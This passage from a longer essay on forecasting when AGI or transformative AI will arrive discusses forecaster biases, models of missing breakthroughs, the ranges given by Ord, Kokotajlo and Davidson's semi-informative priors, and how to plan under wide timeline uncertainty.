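Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes the bias toward underestimating progress look larger. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, which a reader's comment notes was 5 problems out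 of 15. That result immediately showed that the 2030 forecast was too low, but if any of the panel's other 2030 forecasts are too high, nobody will know until the year is over.

Earlier forecasters made the opposite error. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when Simon and others expected far too much. Afterwards, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from those failures. Their caution was justified for decades, but after about 2020 it led them to underestimate progress. Correcting for past bias by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years would have failed in the same way.

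The errors also differ within a single period. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks and revenue growth, while some prominent forecasts about jobs, driving and propaganda predicted change much too early. Individual opinions also differ from each other by far more than any average bias. Even a correction of twenty years would not reconcile the researchers who think AGI already exists with those who expect it after 2065.

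### From one-year questions to ten-year questions

So far, a good record on one-year questions has not identified the people to trust about the next decade. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views of long-run risks, including those from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive position on these risks. However, this evidence concerns the chance of catastrophe by 2100, not the date of an advance.

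In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests that short-term accuracy may not settle the argument about timing, partly because two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 when Ege Erdil was arguing that it was several decades away. They disagreed largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

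Long forecasts can also go wrong because an error in the growth rate compounds, as it did in Cotra's 2020 report. The AI Digest's respondents in effect predicted that AI revenue would grow 2.5-fold in a year when it grew almost 4.8-fold, so their forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. If both rates continued for ten years, it would be too low by a factor of about 600. Someone forecasting at the lower rate would also overestimate the wait for any given level of revenue by 70%, which is eight months on a one-year wait and seven years on a ten-year wait.

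Forecasters' long-term predictions also do not always match their short-term ones. LEAP's median expert expected the 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, in line with a doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would pass eight hours around autumn 2027. But the same panel's median date for eight hours was 2030, which implies that the doubling time would lengthen to more than two years. The superforecasters' date was 2028, much closer to the trend they had used in their short-term forecast.

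Trends do break, so some caution about extending them is sensible. But a forecaster who assumes a fourfold slowdown needs a reason for it, and a good one-year forecast is no evidence that the reason is sound. Scoring only the one-year answers would not have revealed the assumption.

Forecasters have no track record on AGI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as the most important limitation of expert surveys, since experts cannot calibrate themselves on an event that has never happened. A partial test will come in 2030, when the next questions from FRI's 2022 tournament resolve. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

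## What unpredictable gaps mean for forecasts of advanced AI

Any forecast of when AGI will arrive depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are still missing. If none are, extrapolating a trend may give the date. Otherwise, the forecast has to include the time needed to make those breakthroughs, which nobody knows in advance.

### How many breakthroughs are missing?

Some company leaders have spoken as if AGI required no further breakthroughs. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline*, 2026). The same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The requirements he listed were all things a company can get with enough funding: millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars (quoted in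 Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Forethought, March 2026).

In a January 2025 interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Demis Hassabis said AI was still missing a few things, such as reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. A year later he said that continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, "has not been cracked yet". *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) adds better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Reasoning was only on the first list, and models had become much better at it by the time of the second.

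*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't show how many breakthroughs they thought AGI would need. Someone who expected one new training method to be enough could have given the same answer as someone who wanted to start from scratch.

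The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* suggests that AGI needs a whole set of deep ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent or universal computation, and that many of them have to wait for earlier ones. It holds this view without much confidence and calls its probabilities guesses. It also distrusts short lists of what AGI still needs, because the first version of an idea is rarely the most powerful one. People who say "we just need X" therefore make a mistake when they conclude that nothing is left once somebody publishes a version of X. AlphaZero, for example, learned by playing against itself, but a child's play is far richer than that.

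Nobody can determine in advance how many pieces advanced AI still lacks. Missing pieces are easy to list only afterwards, as with the three parts that came together in AlexNet.

### How the number changes the dates

Suppose each missing breakthrough takes ten years on average, and people can start looking for one only after finding the one before.

| Breakthroughs missing | Median wait | 80% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
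|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 years | 1 to 23 years | 22 |
| Two | 17 years | 5 to 39 years | 7 |
| Five | 47 years | 24 to 80 years | 3.3 |
| Ten | 97 years | 62 to 142 years | 2.3 |

If each breakthrough took five years on average, every date in the table would halve and the last column would stay the same. If no more breakthroughs are needed, the forecaster can extend a trend instead. In the earlier example of time horizons, that gave dates from mid-2027 to the start of 2032. The range was wide mostly because nobody knew which time horizon to use as the target.

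Each additional breakthrough that AGI requires lengthens the expected wait but narrows the range of likely dates relative to that wait. Someone who is sure that AGI needs five more breakthroughs, each taking ten years on average, should give it only a 0.4% chance of arriving within a decade. This confidence depends on knowing the average pace of breakthroughs.

The arrival of advanced AI is hardest to forecast when it depends on a single missing breakthrough. According to Leodex's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis in 2026 expected AGI by 2030, give or take a year. An exponentially distributed wait with a median of four years has an 80% interval of 7 months to 13 years. If the wait for continual learning follows this distribution, a one-year margin is far too small. That margin makes sense only if he sees the remaining problems as engineering work that a large team can schedule.

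The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the essay on AGI and existential risk, argues that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high because developers are increasing computation about four times as fast as in most of AI's history. The essay replies that this argument holds only if every necessary input is growing. The supply of people doing deep conceptual work has grown much less than computation, many new researchers pursue similar ideas, and adding people does little to speed up steps that must be done in sequence.

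AI itself might supply the ideas. If it made every discovery ten times as fast, the median wait for five breakthroughs would fall from 47 years to under five. In July 2026, in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord doubted that AI could yet supply such ideas. He said that it could prove statements within an existing theory but had not shown that it could invent a new branch of mathematics. The Riemann proof four months later doesn't clearly resolve this doubt, because a person, Alpöge, supplied one of its key ideas.

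### Ord's and Kokotajlo's ranges

Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after the forecast.

Ord's main argument for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range must assume that equally capable colleagues are almost certainly wrong, but in such disagreements the colleagues are right about half the time. He adds that most of these colleagues have wide ranges themselves. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

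Disagreement explains why Ord's forecast is wide, but not where its median falls. He explained the median to Wiblin by saying that spending on chips cannot keep growing at its recent pace, and that the largest recent gains came on tasks where a computer can check the answer. An AI learning to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, but his forecast also spans a wide range of dates. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. For superintelligence, a reader in the forum discussion of *Broad timelines* gives even wider intervals of 2027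 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Forecast | 10% point | Median | 90% point | 90% point divided by 10% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3 years | 12 years | 100 years | about 33 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord gives it | 1 year | 4 years | over 25 years | over 25 |
| One exponential wait averaging 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years | 22 |

In relative terms, both forecasts are about as wide as the range of likely waits for a single random event, or somewhat wider. The ratio for Kokotajlo is rough, because rounding matters a lot when the lower end is one year. Both forecasts also lean further towards late dates. An exponential wait with Ord's median of 12 years would have an 80% interval of about 2 to 40 years. Compared with that, Ord thinks very early dates are less likely and very late ones much more likely.

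This comparison concerns only the widths of the ranges, so it doesn't show that AI breakthroughs arrive at random. Current research plans and chip orders might already determine the date of a breakthrough, but a forecaster who hadn't seen them would still need a wide range.

### A forecast built on waiting times

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson forecast the arrival of AGI almost entirely from waiting times. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and each year learned only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI did not yet exist.

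If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in X, and n years have passed without success, his preferred rule gives a chance of

m/(X + n + m − 1)

for success within the next m years. Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2, and after 64 years of failure up to 2020 it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. To avoid that rule's even chance of success in the first year, Davidson looked at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and settled on an X between 100 and 1,000. His central value of 300 gives 4% by 2036.

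Davidson then measured attempts by effort instead of years. Each 1% increase in total research work, or in the computation used for the largest systems, counted as one more attempt. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many attempts. The central estimate rose to 8% when he counted research work and to 15% when he counted computation. He combined the three versions, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

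A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI and called the method useless. Davidson had answered part of this in the report, explaining that the trials are a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need, and that a different mathematical form with similar inputs gives similar results. But the method is still weak at the point the reader objected to, because the answer depends mainly on X, which Davidson chose by judgement.

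Six more years without AGI have barely changed the model's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI, which falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370 with X at 300. Effort has meanwhile grown quickly. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or more than triples each year, according to a source list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* In the version of the model based on computation, this growth produces many attempts in a short time.

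The model doesn't use information about what AI can do, so it leaves out the mathematical results of 2026 and would leave out even an AI that fell just short of AGI. Davidson intended his 8% as a starting point to be adjusted with other evidence. Raising it to 50% would take evidence about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. Forecasters who now give AGI an even chance of arriving by the mid-2030s are in effect claiming that what has happened since 2021 is at least that strong as evidence, or that Davidson started too low.

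### After a surprise and after a quiet year

Suppose a forecaster thinks three possibilities are equally likely. In the first, no breakthrough is missing, and AGI will arrive one to five years from now. In the second, one breakthrough is missing, with an average wait of ten years. In the third, five are missing and come one after another, with an average wait of ten years for each. The table shows how the forecast should change. The surprise is a result that the forecaster thinks had a 60% chance if no breakthrough is missing, 40% if one is, and 20% if five are.

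| What has happened | Chance that none, one or five are missing | Median remaining wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33%, 33%, 33% | 7 years | 2 to 59 years |
| A surprising result today | 50%, 33%, 17% | 4 years | 1 to 43 years |
| One year without AGI | 34%, 31%, 34% | 7 years | 1 to 59 years |
| Five years without AGI | 0%, 38%, 62% | 28 years | 3 to 66 years |

The surprise brings the median forward by three years, but the upper end of the range is still more than forty years away. How far the forecast should move depends on how much the three likelihoods differ, not on how impressive the result looks. If the likelihoods are equal, the forecast should not change.

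One year without a breakthrough barely changes the forecast, since even the optimistic view allowed for it, but five such years quadruple the median wait because they rule out the possibility that accounted for most of the early dates. In *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise*, one contributor makes a similar point about 2050. Someone who expects AGI before then and doesn't see it would have to conclude that it is impossible, that it needs much more advanced technology than they thought, or that civilisation has collapsed. If scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, Ord would take this as a sign that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough.

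"Quiet" in this example means only that AGI has not arrived. If capabilities also stopped improving, the forecaster would have reason to doubt the optimistic view long before the five years were up.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project publish their forecast revisions and the reasons for them. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been doubling faster than either expected. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one. At a doubling every four months, that change alone would account for about six months of his shift.

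The forecasts moved again after METR's findings about Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that, before 2029, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November he and all his co-authors thought this was likely to happen in 2027. These dates supersede the forecast that Ord reproduced in March, although the milestone is different.

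Kokotajlo had previously moved his dates later, after starting work on *AI 2027*. Revising in both directions is a good sign, because a forecaster who already expects the next model to raise their probability of AGI by 2030 should raise it now.

### Why one year is a poor summary

Kokotajlo's forecast shows how much uncertainty a single date can leave out. Ord points out that most people would hear "four years" as "between three and five", but Kokotajlo meant that AGI might come next year or might take more than 25. The forecast gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in all later terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have had about a one-in-three chance of preparing for the right one.

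Naming a year can also discredit the people who name it. Ord expected this to happen to the *AI 2027* team because so many outlets reported the scenario as a prediction. In the forum discussion, a co-author explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo changed his mind before they finished, but moving a nearly complete draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work.

Other readers looked for a better way to state the forecast. One proposed giving the dates by which the forecaster sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, much as American universities report the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile test scores of the students they admit. Another replied that three numbers would confuse more than nine in ten of his friends. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

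Two forecasts may also differ because one describes what could happen and the other what will happen. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, but it wants governments to prevent such fast development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and making AI companies more open. If governments agreed, no one could test its forecasts for 2027.

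### Planning for more than one date

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which means preparing for early dates somewhat more than their probability would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. He thinks governments do far too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may do too much, and may be betting on early dates instead of insuring against them. One reader disagreed, saying that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never consider how to solve them if AGI comes soon.

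Slow projects can still be worth starting. If a project does good only after t years, and none if transformative AI comes first, its expected value is its original value multiplied by the probability that transformative AI takes longer than t years. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by then. The book's expected value is therefore 80% of its original value, so writing it is better than immediate work if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good. With Kokotajlo's median of four years until transformative AI, the book's expected value would be less than half the original, and it would have to do more than twice as much good.

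Many slow projects would meet even that standard. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 have since joined. But people remember the successes, and most new organisations never grow that much. Ord guesses that, after allowing for AI, someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. Problems in AI safety also receive less work now than they probably will later, which favours acting immediately.

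Ord would have people specialise in different periods, as long as somebody is working on each plausible one. That may not happen by itself, as the essay on AGI and existential risk explains. Suppose every funder correctly believes that AGI will probably come within ten years, and each pays for the few projects at the top of their list. Projects that would help if AGI took thirty years then get no funding, even though everyone agrees that it might.

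Some measures don't need a date because an observed event can trigger them. Ord compares AI to a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. A nearby town should have an evacuation plan ready for the first signs of an eruption, but also start on earthworks that take years to finish. For AI, he suggests that a moratorium could take effect at a fixed level of capability, or limit how much capability may grow in a year.

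Such a plan requires a good measure of AI capability and enough time to act. A limit based on pretraining loss would have missed the gains from o1 and o3. Companies might also advance to just below the limit and be ready to move quickly once it is lifted. If a safeguard takes two years to put in place after the warning, and the time from warning to danger is exponentially distributed with a mean of five years, the danger arrives before the safeguard 33% of the time.

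Ajeya Cotra told Robert Wiblin that most leading AI companies plan, in some form, to shift much of their AI labour from making AI more capable to making it safe once AI starts to automate AI research. Cotra would use the time before then for inherently slow work, because a large supply of AI labour may do little to speed it up.

### Objections to wide ranges

A politician who hears that AGI might come next year or in thirty years may choose whichever date is more convenient. Ord anticipates this with an analogy. If geologists gave a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town could not ignore it just because they also thought it might not erupt. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* adds that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far off. This reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on preparation.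 A 10% chance of an eruption within three years would more easily justify an evacuation plan than moving the town.

Others find the ranges too vague to use. One reader complained that Ord's examples of transformative AI, such as AI able to take over or AI that makes half of people permanently unemployable, could happen at very different times, and that people would argue for years about whether they had happened. Ord accepted this but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. If he forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, he would have to work out how hard the last 1% are, and then how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. Because his definition is imprecise, nobody will be able to score his forecast cleanly. The width of the range is less of a problem, because someone deciding whether to write the book needs only the chance of transformative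 AI within five years, and a forecast with an interval of 3 to 100 years can still provide that.

The most serious objection is that the evidence already supports a narrower forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord by estimating a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He said that deferring to other experts would hardly change these estimates. His forecast is earlier than Ord's, but these two figures are consistent with a wide range of dates. If the wait followed an exponential distribution with a median of five years, the chance of automation would reach 25% after just over two years and 90% only after nearly 17. Greenblatt also gives other reasons for concentrating on early dates. One is that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates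 is less useful if AGI comes early.

A narrow range comes from extending a trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the factor at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and thought AI could replace the programmers entirely at a factor of about 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, and gives a date of spring 2028. Changing only the present factor to 1.04, roughly his lower bound, moves the date to spring 2030. Changing only the doubling time to three and a half months moves it to late 2027.

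Two other methods, based on time horizons and on revenue, gave him almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But all three methods relied on his own guesses and fed into the same model, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured answers they already believed. Brendan Halstead, another of the authors, lowered the probabilities the model gave him to allow for things it leaves out. He cut the chance of automated programming by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

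Forecasters can give a narrow range of dates for automated programming, which companies can already measure in part. The range for AGI can be narrow only if no breakthrough is missing, or if automated researchers would quickly find any missing ones. The November forecast that AI will be able to replace human researchers during 2027 will soon provide a partial test of those conditions. If 2027 ends without such a system, and nobody has deliberately slowed the work, forecasters should give much more weight to the possibility that a breakthrough is still missing.
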